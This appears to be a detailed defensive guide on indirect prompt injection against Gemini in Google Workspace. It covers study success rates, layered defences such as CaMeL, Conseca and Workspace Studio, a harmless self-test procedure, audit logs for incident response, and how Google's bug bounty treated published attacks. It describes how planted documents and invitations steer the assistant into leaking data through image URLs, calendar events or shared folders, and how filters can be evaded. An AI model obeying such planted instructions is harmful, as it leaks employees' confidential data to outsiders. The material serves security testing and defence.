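
So the result is good evidence against a rate of 30% but poor evidence against 5%. Yang and colleagues also ran each case only once and didn't let an attacker revise the text after a failure.

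#### How the simulation differs from Workspace

The agents ran in a research environment without the classifiers, confirmations and tool rules that Google uses to protect Gemini in Workspace. The study therefore measures only the model's own resistance. It probably overstates the risk from the same text in Workspace, where an attack also has to get past those protections.

The attackers also had better access than most strangers, because they were insiders or collaborators who could create files in shared folders and knew some of the task's vocabulary from work. A stranger can send an email or an invitation but usually has to guess the topic. In a comparison of 20 cases with Gemini 3.6 Flash, removing the keywords lowered the success rate of planted text and scripts only from 75% to 60%.

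Other differences make the study look too optimistic, especially its lack of an adaptive attacker. Task length could make the results either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 57 turns per task, while GeminiJack needed only one search. A long task gives the agent more chances to read the planted text, but also surrounds that text with much more legitimate material.

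#### Leaks inside the company

Models often refused to send secrets to an outside email address or link, yet would put them in a shared folder or calendar event where an unauthorized colleague could read them. They treated this as a normal step in the work. Miggo's calendar attack worked the same way. A company that tests only whether Gemini will email a stranger would miss this kind of leak.

In the study, the researchers also compared planting instructions in new files, named to match the task, with inserting them into a file the agent had read on an earlier run. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases with new files and 10% with altered ones. This helps explain why planted documents work so well, and it means that a stranger who can share a new document but can't edit the company's own files is not at much of a disadvantage.

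### From one retrieval to a week of them

An attack success rate describes one attempt, but a planted document may come up many times. In the earlier example of a department of 40 people, it came up 20 times in a working week. If $p$ is the chance of success at each retrieval and the retrievals are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{20}$$

For a rate of 1%, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For a rate of 10%, it gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so a defence that stops nine attacks in ten would probably fail within the week against a document that stays in place. The upper limit of 9.5% from the APEX-Harm result gives about 86%, so a perfect score over 30 cases isn't enough to tell whether a planted document is a minor risk or a serious one.

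Treating the 20 retrievals as independent is a strong assumption, because they involve the same document and usually the same model. A 10% success rate could mean that every document works one time in ten, or that one document in ten works every time and the rest never work. In the second case, a single planted document has a 10% chance of success over the week, however often Gemini retrieves it.

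Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. Lidzborski said that the same attack may work once in ten tries, which points to chance within the model. A classifier, on the other hand, will probably reach the same verdict each time it reads the same document. Suppose it catches 90% of planted documents for good, and that Gemini obeys each of the others at 10% of retrievals. The average rate per retrieval is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the chance that one planted document succeeds at least once in 20 retrievals is

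$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8\%$$

which is about half the 18% that the simple formula gives for the same average rate.

Correlation doesn't help the defender much if the attacker can plant more than one document. With 20 differently worded documents, each retrieved 20 times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.088)²⁰, or about 84%, assuming the classifier's results for different documents are independent. An attacker with his own Workspace account could also test his wording there first and send only a version that worked. The average rate over many documents would then be a poor guide to the victim's risk, because the attacker would have picked a document that was more likely than average to succeed.

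When a supplier quotes a success rate for attacks, it helps to ask whether the rate is per attempt or per document, how many times the testers repeated each one, and whether they were allowed to change the attack.

### Better detection or restrictions in code

Google Cloud recommends combining fixed controls with defences that depend on a model's reasoning. Lidzborski's own blueprint includes filters that keep known spam away from Gemini. The disagreement is over what a company should rely on when an attacker has studied the filters.

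Employees want the assistant to act on outside content, for instance by booking the time a client proposes or collecting the certificates a customer has asked for. The case for detection and hardening is that a well-trained model can often tell whether an action is a sensible response to that content. Software with fixed rules can detect that outside text has entered the conversation but can't make that judgment, so it has to interrupt a good deal of legitimate work.

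Fixed rules also can't stop Gemini from repeating a false delivery date, because writing an answer is always allowed. Only a classifier or the model itself can help there. Hardening the model seems to be working, since the success rate of static planted text fell from 50% with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0% with 3.8 Flash, while the agents kept all their tools. Training can help even where the user has authorized a malicious program. The generic scripts in APEX-Harm succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% of cases, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed only 3% of them.

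Lidzborski replies that the attacker needs only one wording that works. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, the notes on his talk, describes how each kind of filter can fail. A list of forbidden phrases fails when the attacker encodes them in a way the model can read but the filter can't. A classifier can miss synonyms or a translation into a language that was rare in its training data. Text filters miss instructions inside images or audio. Using a second language model as a judge doesn't solve the problem, because the planted text can include instructions for the judge too.

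His alternative is to decide in code which actions may follow untrusted input. On *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, his resource page for the talk, he advises security teams to stop "chasing the anomalies" and lock down the baseline. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), also mentions policies on chains of actions, meant to contain an agent after it has gone wrong. If the software blocks web requests after Gemini has read company mail, better wording or more retrievals won't help the attacker on that route.

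This argument is very strong for data theft, because stolen data has to leave through a channel that software can monitor. It is weaker when the harmful action looks like ordinary work, because somebody has to decide in advance that an action such as creating a calendar event is risky.

There is also some evidence that the same protections work better with some models than with others. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 406 attacks against OpenClaw, an agent that runs permanently on a user's computer, and two related platforms. SeClaw, a version with added security, reduced the success rate for GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly because its developers had removed features that attackers used. It helped only slightly with Gemini 3 Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it made the results worse for indirect prompt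 injection and for attacks on the agent's stored memory and settings. These are older models on platforms that Google doesn't run, so the rates don't carry over to Workspace, but the results suggest that Google's defences need retesting whenever the model behind them changes.

For a company worried about data theft, Lidzborski has the stronger argument. Hardening is useful because it makes attacks succeed less often, but no published figure shows that the reduction is large enough when a document with planted instructions may sit in a drive for months.

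### CaMeL and the planted delivery schedule

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL in 2025. Its restrictions in code go much further than a list of tool rules. Yang and colleagues describe it as a protective layer that controls information flow and tool use when an agent handles untrusted data.

The design divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the retrieved content, and it writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model processes the content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks tool calls against fixed policies.

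For example, the furniture buyer asks which delivery dates the suppliers have confirmed for spring. A stranger's document about spring deliveries contains instructions to search for salaries and put the results in an image URL.

1. The privileged model reads her question and writes a program that searches for spring deliveries, takes a supplier's name and a date from each result, and displays them in a table.
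2. The interpreter runs the search, which brings up the planted document along with the real ones.
3. The quarantined model reads the planted document. Even if it believes every word, it can't search for anything. It can only return a name and a date.
4. The interpreter displays the table. The program has no step that looks for salaries, so there are none to steal.

The main attraction of the design is that the theft fails even though the model obeyed. The stranger can still put a false date in the table. He may be able to do slightly more if the quarantined model reads several documents at once, because it could enter an image address containing a price from a real contract as the "supplier's name." Having the model read each document separately would prevent this, as would the usual block on outside images.

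#### Requests that need more from the document

CaMeL also handles some follow-up searches that a simple ban would block. In the earlier example of a contract and the emails that mention its number, the program can contain both searches from the start, with a blank for the number. A planted document could try to fill the blank with "salary", and the interpreter would then run a search the buyer never intended, unless it checks that the value looks like a contract number. The attacker would still need a way to get any results out.

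A request to email the delivery schedule to the contact person named in the supplier's file is harder to protect. Sending an email is now part of the legitimate plan, and the planted document can supply the attacker's address. The interpreter tracks that the address came from an outsider's file and the schedule from internal ones, so a policy can block the email or require the buyer's approval. The protection then depends on how well the policy is written and, if the buyer must approve the email, on how carefully she checks it.

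If she says "do what the supplier asks in his latest email", the privileged model can't write a plan, because the plan depends on an email it isn't allowed to read. The system has to refuse, ask her to spell out the task, or let the supplier's text shape the plan, which removes much of the protection. This would probably be rare for someone looking up dates and common for someone who answers customers all day.

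#### Conseca as a lighter design

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, which is probably easier to add to an existing assistant because the agent can plan as usual. Conseca writes a security policy for each task, using the user's request, the tool descriptions and context the developer trusts. Fixed software then checks each action the agent proposes. If the policy forbids an action, the agent gets the reason and can propose another action or ask the user.

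For the buyer's question, a sensible policy would allow searches about deliveries and forbid sending mail. The planted document can't change that policy as long as its text stays out of the trusted context. But if the policy allows every search, the search for salaries goes through, whereas CaMeL would have had no such search to run.

Google mentions neither design in its posts of June 2025 and April 2026, so customers shouldn't assume that either one protects Gemini in Workspace.

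### What Workspace Studio adds

Google has published more detail about the protections in Workspace Studio, where automated workflows are called flows. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes four layers of protection.

The first is a series of classifiers, including a check that Google calls self-reflection. That check compares the prompt, the context and the output to see whether the flow has drifted from its purpose, and stops it if outside content seems to be the cause. If a language model makes that comparison, Lidzborski's objection to judges applies.

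The second layer limits what a flow can reach. Studio gives each flow its own identity, with only the access its tasks require rather than all of its owner's permissions, so a flow that sends email through Gmail can't read Drive or Chat. This is considerably safer than an assistant that can use everything the employee can, and the limit holds even if the model follows the planted instruction. Some risk remains, because a mailbox can contain both data worth stealing and the means of sending it. Quinney says the damage from a compromised Gmail flow is limited to the user's Gmail messages and actions, which for a finance director could be most of what an attacker wants.

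The third layer covers that gap by requiring approval. An administrator setting can require a flow to get its owner's consent before it emails someone outside the company. Administrators should check that setting for any flow that reads mail from strangers.

The fourth layer is data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which restrict what happens to sensitive information. One kind stops Gemini from using Drive files with a certain label, such as "Financial". Another allows an action, blocks it or asks for confirmation, depending on what data the flow has used and who could see the result. Blocking is safer for a flow that runs many times a day, because people can start approving requests out of habit.

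Studio also helps administrators clean up after an attack. Its audit logs record which flow acted and under whose authority, and administrators can pause all flows or withdraw one flow's access to Drive. They can also choose whether colleagues see an action under the flow's name or its owner's. According to Google (2026), this last option is in beta and began reaching customers on 17 August.

Quinney doesn't give success rates for attacks on Studio, so the limits on access and the blocking rules deserve more trust than the classifiers. The manufacturer with 100 suppliers could use them by splitting its automation into two flows. The first would read suppliers' emails and file their certificates in Drive, without permission to send mail. The second would send reminders from an internal list and never read incoming mail. The administrator should check both flows' access in the Admin console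 and make sure suppliers can't edit the list.

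## Testing an organisation's own account safely

No published figure shows how likely Gemini is to obey a planted instruction given a particular company's files and settings. An administrator can measure part of that likelihood by planting a harmless instruction in a test account and asking Gemini ordinary questions. The test covers the first three conditions for a theft (arrival, retrieval and obedience), but not whether data can leave, because testing that would mean sending something out.

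### Setting up the test

1. **Get written permission.** It should come from whoever is responsible for the company's Google account, and name the products, accounts and dates. The administrator should also check Google's terms and tell the security team, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack.
2. **Create an inside test account.** It needs the same edition, organizational unit and Gemini settings as the employees it stands in for. She fills it with a few dozen invented files, emails and events and keeps it out of mailing groups. It may still be able to find files that colleagues have shared with the whole company, which is one reason to keep the planted request harmless.
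3. **Create an outside test account.** This is a new personal Google account that isn't on any allowlist. Google's filters may suspend it, so nothing else should depend on it.
4. **Write two versions of one document.** Both are delivery schedules from an invented supplier, Larkfield Castors, with a date that appears in no other file, such as 14 April. The second version also asks the assistant to add a nonsense word to its answer. It asks for nothing else, and in particular no search, link, image or change to a calendar.
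5. **Start with the clean version.** She shares it from the outside account with the test account alone and asks which delivery dates suppliers have confirmed for spring. If Gemini mentions 14 April, its search can find a stranger's file.
6. **Switch to the planted version.** She withdraws the clean one and asks the same question again, in a new conversation each time because Gemini can refer back to earlier sources.
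7. **Clean up.** She deletes the planted items from both accounts. If Gemini Enterprise keeps an index of the source, she checks after the next sync that the item has gone from there too.

The same procedure works with an email or a calendar invitation. For an invitation, the tester puts the request in the description and then asks about that day's meetings. Gemini in Workspace, the Gemini app and Gemini Enterprise each need a separate test.

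### Reading the results

She should record five things separately for every trial.

| Outcome | How to tell | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The item arrived | It is in "Shared with me", the inbox or the calendar | Sharing and invitation settings |
| Gemini retrieved it | The answer mentions 14 April, or a log shows that Gemini read the file | Search and permissions |
| Gemini cited it | The file is in the list of sources | Retrieval, but only weakly, since the list can be wrong |
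| Gemini blocked it | A warning appears | Google's detection |
| The answer changed | The nonsense word appears | Whether the model obeyed |

A missing nonsense word is hard to interpret on its own. If 14 April is also missing, Gemini may never have retrieved the file, so the trial doesn't show whether it would have followed the instruction. If the date appears without the word, Gemini read the document but didn't follow the instruction. If the clean version comes up reliably but the planted version never does, Google may be filtering out the planted version without a warning.

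The word can also appear when Gemini hasn't followed the instruction. A summary might accurately report that the document contains an instruction to add an odd word, and quote that word. The administrator therefore has to read each answer instead of only searching it for the word.

#### The two warnings

Google gives administrators the wording of two Workspace notifications. "A security risk was identified and blocked" appears when every message or document the prompt refers to is suspicious, or when the conversation itself contains malicious instructions. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" appears when only some of the items are suspicious. After a defence deals with a malicious file, the user sees a security notification with a "Learn more" link (Google, 2025).

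Neither notification names the item that triggered it. An administrator who has planted one document among invented files can make a good guess, but an employee with a full mailbox can't. Whoever sees a warning should take a screenshot, because Google's log of Gemini activity has no field for warnings.

### How many times to ask

Gemini's answers vary, so one trial proves something only if the nonsense word appears. If it never appears in $n$ independent trials, the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves

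$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives a limit of about 9.5% for 30 trials, the same as for Gemini 3.8 Flash's 30 cases in APEX-Harm, and about 1% for 300 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember.

Only trials in which Gemini retrieved the planted document count towards $n$. If Gemini retrieved it in 12 of the 30 trials, the limit is about 22%. A trial that ended in a warning counts if the test is measuring how well the whole product resists the attack, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the filter.

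Three hundred trials at two minutes each take ten hours, and even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier example of a document that comes up 20 times in a week, that rate meant an 18% chance of at least one success. The limit also applies only to what she tested. Testing ten wordings 30 times each gives a less precise result for each wording than testing one wording 300 times, but it is more useful because an attacker will choose his own wording.

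### Why a nonsense word is only a stand-in

A harmless test may overstate or understate the risk. Gemini might comply with an instruction to add a word to its answer, which resembles a formatting preference, but refuse to collect salaries. A classifier may catch an instruction to print a nonsense word, because that is a textbook sign of prompt injection, yet pass text that reads like ordinary office work, like the text in Miggo's invitation.

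If the word appears, a stranger can influence the answers Gemini gives the company, which is worth fixing even though nobody has shown a theft. If it doesn't, the company has learned that Gemini resists this kind of request. I would give the first result more weight.

The administrator can test calendar events, one way data could leave the account, without planting any instructions. Signed in as the test employee, she asks Gemini to create an event with no guests and checks whether it asks for approval first. If it doesn't, she shouldn't rely on a confirmation prompt to stop a planted instruction from creating an event, although Google may apply stricter rules when outside content is involved.

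### When to repeat the test

Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection can't be fixed once and then left alone, and that Google continuously improves its defences. A test result from March may therefore no longer apply in June. Customers can't look up a version number, so the administrator should record the date, the product, the settings and any model name shown on the screen. The test is worth repeating after a new model, a new connector or a change to the sharing settings, and also after a quarter in which Google has announced no changes.

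Small differences between rounds are weak evidence of a change. Suppose the word appears in none of 30 trials in spring and in 3 of 30 in summer. If nothing had changed, all three successes would fall in the summer round about 12% of the time. This result justifies running more trials, but it doesn't show that Google's defences have got worse.

### What Google logs

An administrator who investigates a real incident won't have an invented delivery date to look for, so she depends on the logs.

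| Log | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Workspace | Who used Gemini, when, in which application and for what kind of task | The question, the answer, the files and any warning |
| Drive | Files that Gemini read | A file the user had open in Drive on the web, and perhaps files that outsiders own |
| Gmail | Messages that Gemini read | What Gemini did with them |
| Calendar | New events, added guests and changed descriptions | Apparently, which events Gemini read |
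| Gemini Enterprise usage | Questions and answers, with the right settings | Anything from before someone turned logging on |

The first row comes from Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, which lists every field. Its list of applications doesn't include Calendar, so it is unclear how the log treats questions employees ask there. For the Gemini app, a single category covers everything the user does.

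The "item content accessed" events, which show what Gemini read in Drive, are on by default (Google, 2024), but they may not cover files owned by outsiders. According to Google's *Drive log events*, Google logs most Drive events only for files whose owners have a supported edition. When an outsider shares his own file with an employee, or she views it, his organisation logs the event and hers doesn't. Google doesn't say whether the same rule applies when Gemini reads the file. If it does, the victim's log would omit the planted document in an attack like GeminiJack, so a missing entry wouldn't show that Gemini hadn't read it.

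The administrator can settle this by looking for the Larkfield file in the Drive log after a trial in which Gemini mentioned 14 April. She can also look for "item search performed" events, which include the search terms. Google records these for searches in Drive and through its public interface for developers, but doesn't say whether it also records them for Gemini's searches. If it does, a second search for "salary" would stand out.

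#### Editions and retention

What an administrator can search depends on her edition, her privileges and the log. Google has a basic audit and investigation tool, which since September 2025 has also covered Gmail. The more powerful security investigation tool can also act on what it finds, for instance by deleting a message from mailboxes. As Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* sets out, it comes with these editions:

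- Frontline Standard and Plus
- Enterprise Standard and Plus
- Education Standard and Plus
- Enterprise Essentials Plus
- Cloud Identity Premium

Google keeps the Gemini, Drive, Gmail and Calendar logs for six months, and administrators can't extend that period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. Companies with an eligible edition can keep the Gemini log for longer by copying it to BigQuery, as Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025) describes. Logs from the months when GeminiJack still worked have expired unless somebody exported them.

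Gemini Enterprise keeps its records separately, in Google Cloud. Google's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* tells administrators to turn on the observability settings first. Logging questions and answers requires a further setting, which Google Cloud notes has no effect while the general setting is off. Google's *Manage observability settings* shows that employee-made agents and the Deep Research agent have their own switches. Investigators can't see what Gemini wrote unless its answers are logged, but logging every answer creates a new store of confidential text, so a company should limit who can read it.

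### A suspected incident

Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer finds an event in her calendar that she doesn't remember creating. Its description summarizes a private meeting about a supplier's contract. The company has Enterprise Standard, so the administrator can use the security investigation tool.

She first copies the event's description, guest list and visibility setting, leaving the original in place. If colleagues or outsiders can see the details of the buyer's calendar, she restricts that access immediately.

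Next she looks for the event in the Calendar log. Recent entries can take a couple of hours to appear, and the search shows only the last seven days unless she changes the dates. The log will probably name the buyer as the person who created the event, because Gemini acts through her account. Google's *Calendar log events* describes more useful fields: the application that made the change, whether an AI agent was involved, and whether the user approved the action. But Google so far names the agent's product only for Workspace Studio flows, and the approval field is either "True" or blank. A blank might mean that nobody approved the event, or that Google doesn't yet fill in the field for this kind of action.

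Suppose the log puts the event at 10:42. The administrator then checks the Gemini log for the minutes before. It might show that the buyer had a conversation at 10:41, but not what she asked. The conversation itself may survive if she used the Gemini app and the company had set a retention rule for it in Vault, Google's archiving tool. Google's *How retention works* lists Gemini app conversations among the data such rules cover.

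To find the planted item, she searches three places:

- **Drive:** "item content accessed" events from just before 10:42, bearing in mind that a stranger's file may be missing.
- **Gmail:** "message content accessed" events. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) explains that these carry the client type "API" and the application name "Gemini or Gemini for Workspace". The message ID then leads to the sender and to Gmail's spam verdict.
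- **Calendar:** the buyer's other events around the dates she asked about, since no log seems to show which ones Gemini read. If an invitation came by email from another calendar system, the log also includes the sender's address and a message ID to look up in Gmail, as Google (2018) announced.

Gemini may have read a dozen items in that minute, so being on the list doesn't prove that a file carried the attack. She has to read each candidate, including any text that the application doesn't display. If one contains instructions for an assistant to summarize meetings and create an event, she has strong evidence that it was the source. She still may not learn whether anyone read the stolen summary, because Google's list of Calendar log events doesn't include viewing.

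#### If the data left through an image

An image request leaves much less evidence behind. Browser history lists pages but normally omits the images on them. The browser's developer tools show image requests, but usually only if the tools were open at the time. A copy of the image may remain in the browser's cache for a while, unless the attacker's server disabled caching for it.

Google's logs don't fill this gap. *Gmail log events* includes a field for the address of a link, but it covers links that people click in emails, not in Gemini answers. The Drive log also records addresses, but these are the ones opened by small programs written in Apps Script.

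The company's own network records are a better place to look. A log of domain lookups can show that the buyer's computer looked up an unfamiliar domain at 10:42. A proxy that decrypts web traffic can show the full address, and often which site's page requested the image. The stolen text in the address may be encoded, and decoding it reveals exactly what the attacker received. In Gemini Enterprise, a logged answer might contain the same address. That would show what Gemini tried to send, and the network log would show whether the browser sent it.

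## Reporting a flaw to Google and judging how serious it is

Google pays outsiders for useful reports of flaws through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP). An administrator who has traced a stolen calendar summary to a planted document can report the flaw, and so can a researcher who has only got Gemini to print a nonsense word, but Google would probably treat the two reports very differently.

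### What the AI VRP pays for

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the programme on 6 October 2025. Google had previously handled reports about AI in its Abuse VRP. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, moving them to the new programme gave researchers clearer rules on scope and rewards.

The programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or similar system is integral to the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the highest rewards are for flagship products, including Google Search, the Gemini app, and Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

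TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports eight categories of flaw. The most serious is an attack that changes the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of this flaw in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A report of sensitive data theft earns up to $15,000 in either, or $10,000 in Google's lowest tier of products. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000.

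Miggo's attack, in which Gemini created a calendar event to hold stolen text, arguably fits both categories. A single panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward that applies, so such an attack could earn the larger one.

Most researchers probably earn much less than the maximum. At an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google paid a little over $400,000 for about 70 reports, an average of roughly $5,700. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) reports that the AI VRP paid $350,000 in total.

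#### Where Google draws the line

Accounts of the programme seem to disagree about whether prompt injection qualifies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But according to heise online's *Google*, the qualifying flaws include prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. One example starts with a manipulated calendar entry.

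The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for what an injection achieves and treats the injection itself as a content problem. Google would then pay nothing for a report that a planted document makes Gemini recite a poem, but might pay if the document makes Gemini delete a meeting. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback functions in its products.

Two years earlier, Google (2023) had similarly excluded incorrect output with no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm.

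Researchers must verify a finding themselves and explain the threat it poses in plain language. The amounts and categories above date from October 2025, and Google can change them, so researchers should check the programme's rules page before submitting.

#### Changes to related programmes

Google will automatically disclose reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 from the Google and Alphabet VRP, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can stay anonymous. Google doesn't specify whether this includes the AI VRP. If it does, customers could read Google's own record of a serious Gemini flaw instead of relying on the finder's blog post.

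On 1 October 2026 Google also stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, because automated tools had flooded it with mostly invalid submissions. That programme covers software such as the programming language Go, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause doesn't close the AI VRP.

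### Where to report a flaw in Gemini Enterprise

Gemini in Workspace clearly falls under the AI VRP, but Gemini Enterprise more likely belongs to Google Cloud's programme. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers in principle any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data, and excludes Workspace. Google Cloud lists Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search among its services in a document about legal protection for customers. However, the Cloud programme's rules are older than the AI VRP and don't mention Gemini Enterprise, so it remains unclear which programme covers it.

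Sending a report to the wrong panel shouldn't delay a fix, because Google passes it to another panel if it qualifies for a reward there, though the amount could differ. The Cloud programme pays most for flaws that need no interaction or relationship between attacker and victim. In its top tier of products, it pays $25,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker get around access controls but only read data. For most flaws that need some interaction, it pays $5,000 to $15,000.

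GeminiJack doesn't fit this scheme well. The attacker got data from a company he had no connection with, but Gemini didn't bypass any access controls, because it used the employee's permissions. Google would also have to decide whether sharing a document with an employee who later runs a search counts as interaction between attacker and victim. A researcher therefore has a financial reason to call such an attack zero-click.

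### How Google treated the published reports

The table uses "undisclosed" where Google must have made a decision but the accounts of the attack don't give it.

| Report | Claimed impact | Google's classification | Reward | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | False warnings and altered summaries in Gmail, Slides and Drive | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" | None mentioned | None announced |
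| Tenable on Cloud Assist, December 2024 | Phishing links in log summaries, possible misuse of connected tools | Confirmed, type undisclosed | Paid, amount undisclosed | Links appear as plain text |
| Nassi and colleagues, February 2025 | Theft of meeting titles and an email subject line, control of home devices | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | More confirmations, link checks, classifiers |
| Tenable on search history, April 2025 | Theft of saved information and location after a click | Abuse risk | Paid, amount undisclosed | Google withdrew the model |
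| Tenable on browsing, April 2025 | The same theft without a click | Abuse risk, severity S2 | Paid, amount undisclosed | Google blocked theft through browsing |
| Noma on GeminiJack, mid-2025 | Theft from Gmail, Calendar and Docs | Confirmed, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | Changes to retrieval, separation of two products |
| FireTail, 2025 | False meeting details through invisible characters | "No action" | None mentioned | None announced |
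| SafeBreach, August 2025 | Control of Gemini through phone notifications | Confirmed, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | Improved classifier |
| Checkmarx, October 2025 | Theft through a link the user clicks | "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" | None mentioned | None announced |
| Miggo, published January 2026 | Private meeting details in a new event | Confirmed, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fixed, method undisclosed |

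Google paid for both of the Tenable findings it classified as an "abuse risk." Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define the term as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so Google would rather add protections than remove the feature. For example, Gemini's browsing feature has to send an address to a server to open a page.

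The label S2 can also be confusing because Google has used it in three ways. Google gave it to the browsing flaw as a severity grade in June 2025, before the AI VRP existed. In the AI VRP, S2 is a category of flaw, and in the Cloud programme's reward table it means a product is insecure by default.

A reward doesn't show that Google has fixed a flaw. Google paid for the search-history report after six days, but Tenable didn't get details of the fix until day 112, after Google had twice asked it to delay publication. The browsing flaw took 63 days to fix. Google paid for the Cloud Assist report after seven weeks and fixed the flaw after eleven, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*.

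#### Similar reports, different answers

Google's decisions are hard to explain with one rule. HiddenLayer showed that planted text could make Gemini display a phishing link in Gmail, and Tenable showed the same in Cloud Assist. Google called the Gmail result intended behaviour, but paid for the Cloud Assist report and changed how that product displays links. Tenable had also warned that an attacker might misuse tools connected to Cloud Assist, which may have made its report look more serious. The way the text got in may also have mattered. An outsider could plant it through an ordinary web request that the victim's system logged, and engineers presumably don't expect their logs to contain messages from strangers. Alternatively, two teams at Google may have judged differently.

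The two thefts through clickable links are a closer match. Google rewarded Tenable and withdrew the model, but told Checkmarx that a fix was infeasible. Tenable's attack depended on a website's ability to add searches to someone's history, a specific weakness that Google could remove. Checkmarx objected to the link check in general, which is harder to repair. So Google can mark a report "Won't Fix" because a fix would be impractical, even though data can still be stolen.

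### Is a strange answer a vulnerability?

Google's case for excluding odd output is fairly good. Anyone who can send an employee an email can already put a phishing link in it. If she asks Gemini about the email and Gemini repeats the link, the attacker has gained a new way to deceive her but no access to her data. No code change will make a language model summarize every text faithfully, so Google couldn't fix the problem even if it accepted the report. Google also now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, so paying for reports of odd output would leave it less time for reports of data theft.

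The comparison with ordinary phishing is weak in one respect, because an employee may distrust a stranger's email and still trust a warning from her company's own assistant. In HiddenLayer's Drive test, a file of planted instructions also changed Gemini's answer about a different document, which an ordinary phishing email can't do.

HiddenLayer's Drive test met three of the four conditions for a theft and lacked only a way to get the data out. The researchers' main argument is that if Google treats this as intended behaviour, customers' protection depends on Google having blocked every way out, including those in features it hasn't released yet. A year later, Noma's report showed all four conditions in another Gemini product, where data could leave through an image.

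Google trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions and runs classifiers to find them, so it evidently doesn't consider it harmless when Gemini obeys them. It could still answer that the image was the flaw and that it fixed that flaw. Google told researchers that it "cares deeply" about such issues, and that a reward programme is the wrong way to handle them.

That is a reasonable way to run a reward programme, but for a customer deciding whether to connect a payroll archive, the label "intended behaviour" is closer to bad news. It means that someone has shown Gemini following a stranger's instructions and that Google hasn't promised to change this.

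### Evidence that turns odd output into a security flaw

Suppose the manufacturer's administrator runs the test with the invented supplier and Gemini prints the nonsense word in 8 of 30 answers. Under the AI VRP's terms, she has probably found a content problem. The finding would be more serious if an invented price from the inside test account turned up in the outside one, because private data would have reached someone with no right to it. It would also be more serious if Gemini created an event without the test employee asking for it, since that is an unauthorised change to an account.

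She can contact Google before she has built a complete attack. In its rules, the Cloud programme asks people to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and promises that the panel will consider its maximum impact. But under the same rules, Google judges impact by what the report shows, not by what might be possible. So a partial finding is worth sending, with a clear explanation of what an attacker would still need, but Google may well close it as it closed HiddenLayer's.

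Several details make a report stronger:

- The outside account had no earlier contact with the victim and wasn't on an allowlist.
- The victim's settings were the defaults, or the report lists every difference.
- The victim did only ordinary things, which the report describes in full. The Cloud rules exclude flaws that need "exceedingly unlikely" user interaction.
- The report gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.
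- A server log, screenshot or calendar entry shows where the data arrived.

The Cloud programme pays half the normal reward for a poor report and one and a half times the normal reward for an exceptional one, which must include a root-cause analysis and a workable fix or mitigation. An outsider can't see Google's code but may be able to show, for example, that the product displayed an image written in HTML and blocked the same image in Markdown.

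The rules allow researchers to target only their own accounts. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the disclosure policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". To be eligible for a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix the flaw before they publish, but Google doesn't otherwise try to control what they disclose.

### Whether "zero-click" changes the severity

Press accounts disagree about whether GeminiJack needed user interaction. TechNadu accurately wrote that the attack needed none "beyond a normal search". That search matters to the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to compare flaws.

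CVSS version 3.1 gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is "Medium", 7.0 to 8.9 is "High" and 9.0 or more is "Critical". The person scoring the flaw answers eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is:

- Can the attacker work over a network? For GeminiJack, yes.
- Is the attack complex? Assume that it isn't.
- Does the attacker need an account or privileges on the target system? No.
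- Does a person other than the attacker have to do something? This is the disputed question.

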